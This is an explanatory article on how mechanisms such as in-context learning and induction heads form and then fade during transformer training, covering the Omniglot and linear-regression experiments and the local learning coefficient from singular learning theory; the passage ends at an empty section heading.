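# Transient structures that form and then dissolve during neural network training

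## What it means for a structure to form and dissolve during training

A transient structure is an internal mechanism of a neural network that forms during training, shapes the network's outputs for a time, and later stops doing so. The best-studied case involves in-context learning (ICL), the ability to solve a task from examples in the input without changing the network's weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that ICL often fades, although researchers had mostly assumed that a network would keep it once acquired. Their networks gained and then lost ICL while training on the same kind of data throughout, and their error on that data kept falling as ICL faded.

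Strictly, a result like this shows only a transient behaviour, a pattern of outputs that appears and then disappears. Researchers would have to examine the network's internals at several points in training to learn whether a mechanism also formed and dissolved. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should treat every finished model as a snapshot of a process in time. Transience is a good reason to do so, because a network that had an ability and lost it may end up looking much like one that never had it.

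### Training as the lowering of a loss

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training examples. When the network chooses among words or labels, the usual loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69; a probability of 0.99 costs 0.01. The training loss is the average over all P examples,

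L(θ) = (1/P) Σ ℓ(y, f(x; θ)),

where θ stands for all the weights together, f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x, y for the right answer and ℓ for the loss on that one example.

Gradient descent lowers the loss L in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and then moves every weight a little in the opposite direction: θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ, where η is the learning rate. If the gradient for some weight is 2 and η is 0.01, that weight falls by 0.02. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the loss fluctuates as it falls. Researchers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and nearly everything known about transient structures comes from comparing them.

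The gradient depends only on the slope of the loss at the current weights, so a solution close to the starting point can form even if a better one exists farther away. The loss depends only on outputs, so two networks with the same outputs on the training examples have the same loss even if they compute those outputs differently. Averaging the loss over examples can also hide abrupt changes. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which particular skills improved abruptly while the overall loss curve stayed smooth. The researchers saw these gains only when they split the loss by type of example.

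### The parts of a transformer, and the induction head

Most of the evidence comes from small transformers. The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and may be images and labels in an experiment. For each position in the sequence, the network holds a vector, a list of numbers that initially represents the token there. Every later component reads from this vector and adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel between components.

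The components are arranged in layers, each typically containing several attention heads followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with keys computed at the positions it can read from, then copies a blend of information from the best-matching positions to the current one. The MLP is a feedforward network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

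The residual stream has limited room. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues calculated that the layers below the midpoint of a 50-layer transformer together have about 100 times as many. Two mechanisms in one network may therefore compete for space in the stream, and Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that in-context learning fades partly because of this competition.

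The standard example of a structure is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier match for the current item and copies what followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as completing the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B]. One of the paper's examples is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat …", where the head predicts the next word as follows.

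1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of "sat" now carries the information that "cat" came just before.
2. At the last position the current token is "cat". In the second layer, the induction head forms a query that matches any position whose preceding token was "cat", and the position of "sat" fits.
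3. The induction head copies "sat" to the output, which raises the probability of "sat" as the next word. Once "sat" is in place, the same steps give "on".

The mechanism needs two layers because the match in the second layer depends on what the first layer wrote. It doesn't need stored knowledge of cats. Elhage and colleagues ran such heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, and the heads still attended to the right places.

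Ablation is the basic way to test whether a head does this work or only appears to. Researchers switch a component off and measure how the outputs change. Olsson and colleagues did this more than 50,000 times across 34 transformers. They also found that induction heads form in a narrow window early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and that the models gain most of their in-context learning ability in the same window. They rate the evidence that the heads cause this gain as strong for small attention-only models and mainly correlational for large ones. The measured ability then stayed constant in these language models for the rest of training, which probably helped lead researchers to assume by default that such structures persist.

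### One task with two solutions

Suppose every training sequence consists of two labelled items and a query, and each item keeps the same label throughout training. Item X has label 24 and item Y has label 25. These labels come from an example in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025). The network receives X 24, Y 25, X and must produce 24.

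The model can match the query with the earlier X and copy the label that followed, which is in-context learning. It can also use in-weights learning (IWL), which means answering from associations stored in the weights, regardless of the examples in the input. Here the weights would store the pair X–24, and the model would not need the two examples.

Both solutions give 24. If each gives it a probability of 0.99, each has a loss of 0.01, so the training loss can't show which one the network is using. Watching the loss fall doesn't help either. A drop from 0.01 to 0.001 means that the probability of the right answer rose from 0.99 to 0.999, which could happen while the network kept using either solution or while it switched from one to the other.

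Relabelled examples separate them. Researchers take a checkpoint, leave its weights alone, and feed it sequences on which the two solutions disagree:

| Sequence | Answer by ICL | Answer by IWL |
|---|---|---|
| Training: X 24, Y 25, X | 24 | 24 |
| New labels: X 0, Y 1, X | 0 | 24 |
| Flipped labels: X 25, Y 24, X | 25 | 24 |
| No match: Z 26, Y 25, X | nothing to copy | 24 |

In 2023, Singh and colleagues relied on the test with new labels. They counted only the outputs 0 and 1, so guessing scores 50%, and a network can beat that only by referring back to the examples. High scores on such tests are more informative than low ones, because the test sequences differ from anything in training and a network may fail on them for that reason rather than because it lacks the ability. Singh and colleagues make this point about their own test of in-weights learning, where accuracy rose very slowly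 even though accuracy on the training sequences was already 100%.

### What may lie behind a lost ability

If the test with new labels shows in-context learning at one checkpoint but not at a later one, quite different changes inside the network could have caused the loss.

When a structure dissolves, the weights may no longer carry out its computation. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) measured something close to this in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network can predict such a sequence by counting which states followed earlier occurrences of the current state, which an induction head can do. It can also recognise which training chain produced the sequence and use the stored probabilities for that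 chain. With an intermediate number of chains, the network first predicts by counting and later shifts gradually to using the stored probabilities.

To see what changed inside the network, Gibson and colleagues tracked how strongly the second layer attended to states that came right after earlier occurrences of the current one. This matching is strong in the counting phase but weak in the memorising phase, when the second layer spreads its attention across the whole sequence. The first layer's attention to the previous state, which the matching depends on, is strong in both phases, so only the matching half of the circuit has dissolved.

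Alternatively, the mechanism may remain and be outweighed. Gibson and colleagues write the prediction of a network with two competing subcircuits, a and b, as a mixture,

π ≈ ϑ π_a + (1 − ϑ) π_b,

where ϑ, between 0 and 1, is the share of subcircuit a. Take the flipped sequence from the table. Let a be the in-context subcircuit, with a probability of 0.99 on 25 and 0.01 on 24, and let b be the stored one, with the reverse. When ϑ is 0.9, the network gives 25 a probability of 0.89. When ϑ is 0.1, the figure is 0.11. The answer has changed from 25 to 24 although neither subcircuit has. Training also has less effect on the loser, because the gradient that reaches each subcircuit shrinks with its share. Gibson and colleagues use the formula to explain which of two unfinished subcircuits wins, but the arithmetic is the same for a finished one that loses ground.

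If ablating the dominant mechanism restores the old ability at once, with no further training, then the old mechanism was there all along. A weaker sign is that the network still beats chance on new labels but follows the stored labels on flipped ones. Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that two strategies coexisted in their network from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, while the balance between them shifted.

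However, a structure that remains from early training doesn't necessarily benefit the finished network. Biderman and colleagues give the example of selective neurons, which respond to one class of output and once seemed a promising way to interpret networks. Later studies found that these neurons harm performance and are left over from early training.

The third possibility is that parts of the mechanism survive and are reused for something else. Singh and colleagues (2025) studied a network with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. In-context learning was replaced by a hybrid they call context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), which uses stored associations to pick an answer from the labels present in the input. During the switch, the induction heads in the second layer hardly changed, while the heads in the first layer went from attending to the previous token to attending to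 the current one.

To test this, the researchers put the second-layer weights from the end of training into earlier checkpoints. This restored the earlier behaviour, including in-context learning, except at checkpoints from the initial flat stretch of training. A part that still supports the old ability when combined with the old weights from the rest of the network has survived in a new role. Ablation alone could not show this, because removing a shared part damages both abilities.

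In the Markov-chain networks, the first half of the induction circuit survived and the second half lost its function, whereas the reverse happened in the network without MLPs. Only half of the circuit lost its function in each case, so it would be too coarse to say that the induction head disappeared. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and architectures differ.

### The puzzle

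The simple-before-complex claim is that networks acquire structure in order of increasing complexity. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a precise version in which a network first behaves as if it had one working unit, then two, and so on.

"Simple" has no single meaning in this literature. Zhang and colleagues count hidden neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. Other work measures how rapidly a function varies with its input or how many linear pieces it has, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes these notions as not equivalent. Still, the claim suggests a cumulative process, in which each stage keeps and refines what came before. A network that builds a working solution and then abandons it does not obviously fit.

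Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, call it paradoxical that gradient descent often reaches a generalising solution before a memorising one. When the training data contain a finite number of tasks, the memorising solution, which treats every input as an instance of one of those tasks, has the lowest possible training loss. The generalising solution also works on new tasks from the same source, but it has a higher training loss. The order is also the reverse of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns a general rule.

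The gradient carries only local information, so training may first find a solution that is easier to reach than the better one that replaces it. Even a solution with perfect accuracy leaves a little loss to remove, which could explain why it later disappears. In 2023, Singh and colleagues conjectured that attention never matches an earlier example quite perfectly, and that stored associations avoid the small loss this causes. These two ideas do not yet amount to an explanation, since ease of access would explain only why in-context learning arises, and a lower final loss only why it disappears.

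## Two measured cases: classifying characters and fitting lines from examples

Researchers have measured transience most thoroughly in two small settings. In one, a transformer labels images of handwritten characters, and in the other, it fits a linear function to a few numerical examples. In both, a generalising solution appears early and is later replaced. An explanation of transience should account for this pattern and its details, especially how the training data change the size and timing of the effect.

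### Labelling handwritten characters

For their 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from different alphabets with 20 drawings of each. Their standard training set has 1,600 characters, each with a fixed label. A training sequence consists of eight labeled drawings followed by a ninth, the query, whose label the network must produce. Three of the eight show the same character as the query, and three more show one other character, so that the network can't succeed by naming the most frequent label.

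As in the earlier example with X and Y, a network can answer every training sequence by either in-context learning (ICL) or in-weights learning (IWL). The researchers estimate that the drawings can form more than 10²⁷ sequences, so the same one hardly ever appears twice in training. The network can still memorise which label belongs to which character.

The standard network has 12 layers and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. A small image network, trained along with it, turns each drawing into a vector. Training ran for up to 50 million steps of 32 sequences each, from two random starting points per setting.

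The ICL test uses the new labels 0 and 1, and each of its sequences contains four drawings of each of two characters. The IWL test has no match in the context, and guessing is correct 1 time in 1,600.

Accuracy on the ICL test rose to a peak and then declined slowly, while accuracy on the IWL test rose slowly and the training loss continued to fall. Chan, Santoro and colleagues had trained networks in the same setting in 2022 but saw no decline, because they stopped after 500,000 steps, before ICL accuracy had peaked. The later training runs were a hundred times as long.

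In the 2022 experiments, ICL faded when some training sequences contained no match for the query. This is unsurprising, since the network can't answer these queries by copying from the context and has to store their labels. In the 2023 experiments, ICL faded even though the network could answer every query by copying.

Singh and colleagues then varied the network and the data:

| Change | Peak of ICL accuracy | Decline after the peak |
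|---|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent change | About as steep |
| More drawings per character (10, 15, 20) | Higher | Steeper |
| More characters | Higher | Gentler |
| Moderate skew in character frequency | Much later | Gentler |
| Extreme skew | ICL never appears | – |

Adding layers did not prevent the decline, and an 18-layer network peaked lower than the 12-layer one. The kind of extra data mattered more than the amount. One comparison used two training sets of 256,000 drawings each, one with 20 drawings of each of 12,800 characters and the other with 160 drawings of each of 1,600 characters. (The researchers made additional characters and drawings by rotating and flipping the originals.) The set with more characters gave a higher peak and a slower decline. Singh and colleagues suggest this may be because each character appears less often, which would give the network less opportunity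 to store its label.

The results on skew fit that suggestion. In a Zipf distribution, the frequency of the character with rank r is proportional to r^(−α). At α = 1, the most common of 1,600 characters appears 1,600 times as often as the rarest, and the network is slow to learn the labels of the many rare characters. At α = 2, the most common character makes up about 61% of draws, so a network can do well by storing a few labels.

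In runs where ICL appeared, none of these changes to the data stopped its decline, but penalizing large weights throughout the network did, for as long as the researchers trained. ICL also faded when they replaced the drawings with token vectors from LLaMA, a family of language models, grouped into 3,200 classes of five similar tokens. With these vectors, ICL peaked lower and sooner, and it was less reliable, never appearing from at least one starting point.

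How early the decline appears depends on the test. Singh and colleagues also used the flipped-label test in shorter runs, with drawings that a fixed image network had already encoded. With 12,800 characters, networks followed the context more than half the time at first but later did so less often, and this decline was clear before the standard ICL test showed any. With 1,600 characters, they never followed the context as much as 50% of the time. Even at the peak of ICL, these networks relied heavily on stored labels.

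In another variant of the test, the researchers took IWL test sequences and attached the query's correct label to one of the unrelated drawings in the context. Accuracy improved, even though the drawing gave no information about the query. The networks were evidently using the labels in the context to narrow down the answer, as in the hybrid strategy (CIWL) that the 2025 study of the network without MLPs later identified.

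The effect does not require images or a deep network. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) reproduced it in *Softmax > Linear* with a single attention layer followed by an MLP. Their inputs are points on a sphere, and each input takes the label of the nearest of five randomly drawn reference points. The network sees 30 labelled points and has to label another. During training the labels come from M fixed sets of reference points, and the ICL test uses new sets.

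With M = 2, the network went straight to memorising. With M = 4, 8 or 16, accuracy on new sets rose and then slowly fell. For M = 16, the researchers confirmed that accuracy on the training sets kept improving during this time. With M = 512 or 2,048, ICL largely persisted.

In this set-up each input vector includes its own label, so one attention layer can match and copy without a previous-token head. Transience therefore doesn't depend on the two-layer induction circuit. The network is also simple enough that its weights can be interpreted. At the peak they resembled, with some noise, weights that Dragutinović and colleagues had worked out by hand for learning from the context. By the end of training they no longer did. The comparison is informal, but it covers the mechanism as well as the outputs.

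### Fitting lines from examples

For linear regression, we can write down exactly what the best generalising or memorising network would output, which nobody can do for the character task. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) set up the version of this task that later work has used.

A task is a vector w of eight numbers. Each input x is also a vector of eight numbers, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and its target is y = w·x plus noise with variance σ². A sequence contains 16 such pairs from a single task, and the network predicts each target from its input and all the earlier pairs. The training loss is the squared error averaged over the 16 predictions. Before training, the researchers draw M tasks from a standard normal distribution. Every training sequence uses one of these tasks,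 with newly drawn inputs and noise.

The generalising solution, ridge, estimates the task as

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the earlier inputs, y lists their targets and I is the identity matrix. It then predicts ŵ·x for the next input. This is ordinary least squares with a pull towards zero, which the term σ²I supplies and which weakens as examples accumulate. Ridge makes no reference to the training tasks. It has the lowest possible error when tasks come from the whole normal distribution.

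The memorising solution is dMMSE, short for discrete minimum mean squared error. Its estimate is a weighted average of the M training tasks,

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

where j runs over the earlier examples and the weights pᵢ add up to 1. A training task that fits the examples well gets a large weight. For any finite M, this predictor has the lowest possible training loss.

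A one-dimensional case shows the difference. Each task is a slope, and the training set contains two slopes, 1 and −0.5. The noise variance is 0.125, and the only example so far is x = 1, y = 0.8.

- Ridge gives 0.8 / (1 + 0.125) = 0.71.
- For dMMSE, slope 1 misses the target by 0.2, so its weight is proportional to exp(−0.04/0.25) = 0.85. Slope −0.5 misses by 1.3, which gives exp(−1.69/0.25) = 0.001. The weighted average is 0.998, or about 1.0.

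If the example came from the training task with slope 1, dMMSE is almost exactly right and ridge is far off. If it came from a new task with slope 0.8, ridge is closer, and more data increases its advantage. After ten examples at x = 1 with an average target of 0.8, ridge gives 8/10.125 = 0.79. With more examples, the ridge estimate converges on 0.8, while the dMMSE estimate converges on 1, the nearer of the two stored slopes.

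Memorising here thus differs from in-weights learning in the character task, because a dMMSE predictor still needs the examples in the input to determine which stored task applies. A network that moves from ridge to dMMSE loses the ability to handle tasks it has not stored. The difference between the two predictors shrinks as M grows, because a larger set of training tasks covers the possible tasks more densely.

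### How the outcome depends on the number of tasks

Raventós and colleagues found that trained networks match dMMSE when M is small and ridge when M is large. They located the boundary, called the task diversity threshold, by varying the amount of training. In eight-layer networks, more training moved the predictions away from ridge when M was just below the threshold and towards ridge when M was above it. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks in these networks, and between 2,048 and 4,096 in smaller, four-layer networks.

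Below the threshold, the smaller networks first approached ridge and then moved away. The step of closest approach grew roughly as M^0.47 up to M = 1,024, so doubling the number of tasks multiplied that step by about 1.4. Raventós and colleagues used these curves mainly to check that the threshold was not just a result of too little training. Training four times as long, for 2 million steps, did not move the threshold. It is still not known why networks above the threshold stay with ridge, even though dMMSE would give a lower training loss.

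Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, singled out the approach and retreat as a distinct phenomenon, which they called forgetting. They trained an eight-layer network for each number of training tasks M, using powers of two from 2 to about a million. With 2 to 8 tasks, error on new tasks never improved. With 16 to 64, it improved somewhat and then worsened until the network matched dMMSE. Forgetting was clearest with 128 to 2,048 tasks, where error on new tasks fell until it equalled error on the training tasks and matched ridge. It then rose, and the network ended training between ridge and dMMSE. With 4,096 or more tasks, the networks matched ridge and stayed there.

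Forgetting persisted when Panwar and colleagues changed the network's size or the learning rate. For M between 256 and 2,048, forgetting increased with network size. It also increased with input dimension in a comparison of 3, 8 and 16 dimensions.

The boundary of 4,096 tasks is well below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found for eight-layer networks, but the two groups used different criteria. Panwar and colleagues judged each network by its behaviour over a single run. In the comparison of training lengths, networks with 4,096 tasks were still drifting away from ridge as training increased, so a network that appears to have settled may still be changing slowly.

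Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed measurements in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* and call the effect transient ridge. Their main network has two layers and 2.65 million parameters, and they trained it for 150,000 steps with noise variance 0.125. They varied the number of tasks, M, from 1 to 32,768, and in an additional run they drew a new task for every sequence (M = ∞). All runs began from the same initial weights. The training sets were nested, so all of them included the first task.

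| Training tasks (M) | Error on new tasks during training | Final behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Hardly falls | dMMSE |
| 6 and 8 | Falls partway, then rises | dMMSE |
| 16 to 128 | Falls towards the error of ridge, then rises to that of dMMSE | dMMSE |
| 182 and 256 | Falls, then rises partway | In between |
| 362 and above | Falls and stays low | Ridge |

The threshold is far lower than in the earlier experiments, but these networks are shallower and wider and the noise is different, so the thresholds aren't directly comparable. The threshold also isn't sharp. At M = 362, 512 and 724, error on new tasks was lowest between steps 28,000 and 40,000, so these networks must also have become slightly worse afterwards, although they ended close to ridge. Three smaller versions of the network behaved similarly, with slightly lower thresholds.

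More tasks also delayed the turning point, the step at which error on new tasks is lowest, from step 2,570 at M = 16 tasks to step 14,700 at M = 128. The increase was uneven, with the turning point at step 3,300 for 46 tasks and step 9,200 for 64. Eight times as many tasks delayed it by a factor of 5.7, whereas the M^0.47 rule predicts a factor of 2.7. All these turning points fall within the first 50,000 steps, when the learning rate was still rising from zero, so later steps changed the weights more than earlier ones. The direction of the effect is well supported, but the step counts don't establish a general law.

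*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives such a dependence for a simpler task. Each training document contains T words drawn from one of M topics, and a topic is a list of probabilities for a vocabulary of K words. The generalising solution uses only word counts. After t words, it assigns probability (c + 1)/(t + K) to a word that has occurred c times. The memorising solution infers which stored topic the document came from. To learn the topics, a network must estimate about M × K numbers. With N documents, the best possible learner's loss is still about M(K − 1)/(2NT) higher than that of a predictor given the topics, so more topics require more data. The amount of data needed to learn the counting rule doesn't depend on M.

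Their one-layer transformer behaved accordingly. With 512 topics and 32 words, its loss on new topics first fell towards that of the counting rule as N increased, then rose. The curve compares amounts of training data, not steps within one run, so it closely parallels transience but is not quite another instance of it. The effect of M on the final network is also widespread. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that in every setting tested, including linear regression, networks shifted from memorising to generalising as the number of tasks grew.

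### Tracing the path of a network's predictions

Error on new tasks shows that a network has come close to ridge, but it doesn't measure what happens on the training tasks. To track behavior on those tasks too, Carroll and colleagues used joint trajectory PCA. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of data points varies most, so that a plot in two or three dimensions can summarize data with thousands. Joint trajectory PCA has four steps.

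1. Take 512 test sequences from the task that all training sets share. At each checkpoint, record the network's 16 predictions for each sequence, which makes a list of 8,192 numbers.
2. Stack the lists from all 2,203 checkpoints of every network, whatever its M, into one large table.
3. Apply PCA to the table. Each checkpoint becomes a point, and each training run becomes a curve through the points.
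4. Compute the predictions of ridge and dMMSE on the same sequences and mark them in the same plot. They play no part in choosing the directions.

The first component mostly tracked how far training had progressed. The second correlated with the difference between ridge and dMMSE, although PCA was not set up to find it. Networks trained on few tasks went directly to dMMSE. As M increased towards the threshold, the curves bent further towards ridge before turning to dMMSE, and above the threshold they went to ridge and stayed there. The detour towards ridge is therefore visible on a training task as well as on new ones.

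The third to fifth predictions in each sequence contributed most to the second component. At those points the network has seen fewer examples than the task has dimensions, so the examples alone can't determine the answer and the two solutions differ a lot.

A bend in such a plot can also be an artefact, because PCA produces smooth waves even when a system with many dimensions drifts at random. If s runs from 0 at the start of the recording to 1 at its end, the first component roughly follows cos(πs) and the second cos(2πs), up to scale. Since cos(2πs) = 2cos²(πs) − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola with a turning point halfway along, although the system never turned towards or away from anything. Curves like this, whose coordinates are two waves of different frequency, are called Lissajous curves.

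Carroll and colleagues combined evenly spaced checkpoints with others concentrated early in training, and the curves looked noticeably different when they used only the evenly spaced ones. The first two components also capture just 27.5% of the variation in the predictions. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat the bend as meaningful only because the second component turns at the same steps at which error on new tasks, measured separately, reaches its minimum.

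## The view that training trades loss against complexity, measured by the local learning coefficient

The memorising solution's lower loss explains why it eventually replaces the generalising solution, but not why the generalising solution comes first. Panwar and colleagues suggested that the order comes from a bias towards simplicity, but a constant bias would not explain the later switch. Carroll and colleagues combine the two ideas. They propose that training trades loss against complexity, favouring simpler solutions early on, even if they are less accurate, and more accurate solutions later, even if they are more complex. Ridge would then appear first because it is simpler than dMMSE, and be replaced because its loss is higher.

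The proposal explains something only if researchers can measure complexity independently of the order in which the solutions appear. Earlier studies of networks that learn simple solutions before complex ones tended to devise a new complexity measure for each type of model. Carroll and colleagues use the local learning coefficient (LLC), which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different weight settings give the same outputs.

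### Complexity as a matter of volume

At a minimum of the loss, some small changes to the weights raise the loss much less than others. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. This volume shrinks as ε shrinks. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC as the exponent λ that describes how fast it does so:

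V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) for small ε.

Here c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number. When m is 1, as in the examples below, the logarithm drops out and V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ.

Even with a single weight θ, two minima can have different local learning coefficients λ. If the loss is θ², it stays within ε of its minimum for θ between −√ε and √ε. That interval has width 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is θ⁴, the interval has width 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. With ε = 0.0001, the widths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the weight can be ten times less precise in the second case.

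The minimum of θ² is regular, meaning that the loss rises quadratically in every direction. For a regular minimum with d weights, V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2), and λ is half the number of weights. The minimum of θ⁴ is degenerate, meaning that in some direction the loss rises more slowly than quadratically, or not at all. A weight that behaves like θ⁴ adds 1/4 to λ, and a weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing. This is why Carroll and colleagues describe the LLC as a kind of effective parameter count.

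With two weights, degeneracy can make a larger difference. Lau and colleagues compare the losses θ₁² + θ₂² and θ₁²θ₂⁴. The low-loss region of the first is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. The second loss is zero along both axes, so its low-loss region is a cross. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the cross has area 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. When ε = 0.0001, the cross has an area of 0.76 and the disc has an area of 0.0003, in a square of area 4.

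A solution with a low LLC is therefore simple in the sense that it leaves most of the weights free to vary. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. The LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates for the weights, but it depends on the architecture and the training data. The formulas for ridge and dMMSE therefore have no LLC of their own; only networks that implement them do.

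### From volume to a preference between solutions

Singular learning theory connects this volume to Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability φ(θ) for every setting of the weights. After n training samples, the probability of a setting is proportional to φ(θ) exp(−nLₙ(θ)), where Lₙ is the average loss on those samples, measured as a negative log-likelihood. This updated distribution is called the posterior. The total for a region U around some solution is

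Z(U) = ∫_U exp(−nLₙ(θ)) φ(θ) dθ,

and the free energy of the region is F(U) = −log Z(U). The lower the free energy, the more of the posterior lies in that region.

A rough argument shows how λ enters. A setting whose loss is 1/n above the minimum has its factor exp(−nLₙ) reduced by e, or about 2.7, and settings with a much larger excess contribute almost nothing. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nLₙ(θ*)) times V(1/n), where θ* is the minimum, and V(1/n) is proportional to n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this product is nLₙ(θ*) + λ log n. Watanabe's free energy formula, which Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, also use, makes the argument precise and adds the smaller terms:

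F = nLₙ(θ*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that does not grow with n.

The remainder includes the effect of the prior.

Now take two regions, one around a generalising solution and one around a memorising solution. The log-odds between them is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which equals the difference between their free energies. If the smaller terms cancel,

log (p_gen / p_mem) = F_mem − F_gen ≈ n (L_mem − L_gen) + (λ_mem − λ_gen) log n.

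If the memorising solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and an LLC higher by 30, the log-odds against it are 30 log n − 0.01n, where log is the natural logarithm.

| Samples (n) | Complexity term | Loss term | Log-odds for the generalising solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 207 | −10 | 197 |
| 10,000 | 276 | −100 | 176 |
| 31,000 | 310 | −310 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 345 | −1,000 | −655 |

The simpler solution has the higher probability until n reaches about 31,000, where n / log n equals 30 / 0.01 = 3,000. The order then switches, even though neither solution has changed, because the loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only in proportion to log n. The loss term therefore always outweighs the complexity term once n is large enough.

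The switch is also abrupt. At n = 30,500 the odds are still more than 100 to 1 for the generalising solution, but at n = 31,500 they are about 70 to 1 against it. Reducing the loss gap from 0.01 to 0.001 delays the switch from n = 31,000 to about n = 386,000.

### Predictions for few, some and many tasks

In linear regression, both gaps should depend on the number of training tasks M. With more tasks, ridge comes closer to the lowest possible loss, so the loss gap shrinks. At the same time a network has to store more tasks to carry out dMMSE, which should require precise values for more weights and so raise its LLC. Carroll and colleagues derive a prediction for each of three ranges:

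| M | dMMSE compared with ridge | Predicted course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Much lower loss, lower LLC | Straight to dMMSE |
| Intermediate | Lower loss, higher LLC | Towards ridge, then to dMMSE, with a later turn for larger M |
| High | Slightly lower loss, much higher LLC | To ridge, with no departure by the end of training |

When M is low, both terms of the log-odds disfavour ridge, so training should never favour it. When M is high, the formula taken literally still implies an eventual crossover, but long after the run ends. Between these ranges the preference is weaker, so Carroll and colleagues expect gradual changes from one pattern to the next.

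All of this agrees with what they observed. One principle accounts for why transience is absent at both ends of the range and present in the middle, and why the turning point comes later as M grows. The view's main attraction is its generality. It doesn't depend on the details of regression or attention heads, so it could also apply to the character task and to other cases in which a less accurate solution comes first.

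However, earlier experiments had already revealed the general pattern, which would be easy to fit if both the loss gap and the LLC gap were adjustable. Researchers can easily measure the loss gap by evaluating ridge and dMMSE directly on data from any M tasks. The LLC gap must be measured separately, without using the order in which the solutions appear.

### How to estimate the LLC

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead measure how much the loss rises, on average, when the weights wander near a trained solution θ*. The wandering follows the distribution

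p(θ) ∝ exp(−nβ Lₙ(θ) − (γ/2) ‖θ − θ*‖²).

The first term keeps the loss low, and the second, whose strength is γ, keeps the weights near θ*. The product nβ controls how strongly the loss restrains the wandering. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ (average of Lₙ(θ) − Lₙ(θ*)).

The one-weight examples show why this works. If the loss is θ² and the pull towards θ* is negligible, the average loss under this distribution is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. If the loss is θ⁴, under the same condition, the average is 1/(4nβ) and the estimate is 1/4. Both estimates match the exponents found from the widths of the intervals.

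To draw samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy variant of ordinary training:

1. Start from the trained weights θ*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a random batch, and move the weights a little against it.
3. Pull the weights slightly back towards θ*, and add random noise to each of them.
4. Repeat many times, discard an initial stretch called the burn-in, and average the loss over the remaining steps.

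Each step costs about as much as a step of training, which makes the method feasible for large networks.

Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinearity between them. The exact learning coefficients of these networks are known, and the estimates matched them in networks of up to 100 million weights, even at minima found by training. The exact values for transformers are unknown, so estimates there are reliable mainly for comparing similar networks.

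*From Global to Local* (2025) tests several samplers on deep linear networks and finds that adaptive ones, which adjust the step size for each weight, estimate the LLC better than plain SGLD. For general weights, the benchmark stops at networks with about 10,000 weights because computing the exact LLC is too slow for larger ones. The estimator also assumes that θ* is a minimum. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) points out that training doesn't guarantee this, and that the estimate can be negative if the sampler finds a sizeable region with lower loss nearby. The true LLC is never negative, so researchers can at least recognize a negative estimate as an error.

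### The LLC of ridge and dMMSE at the end of training

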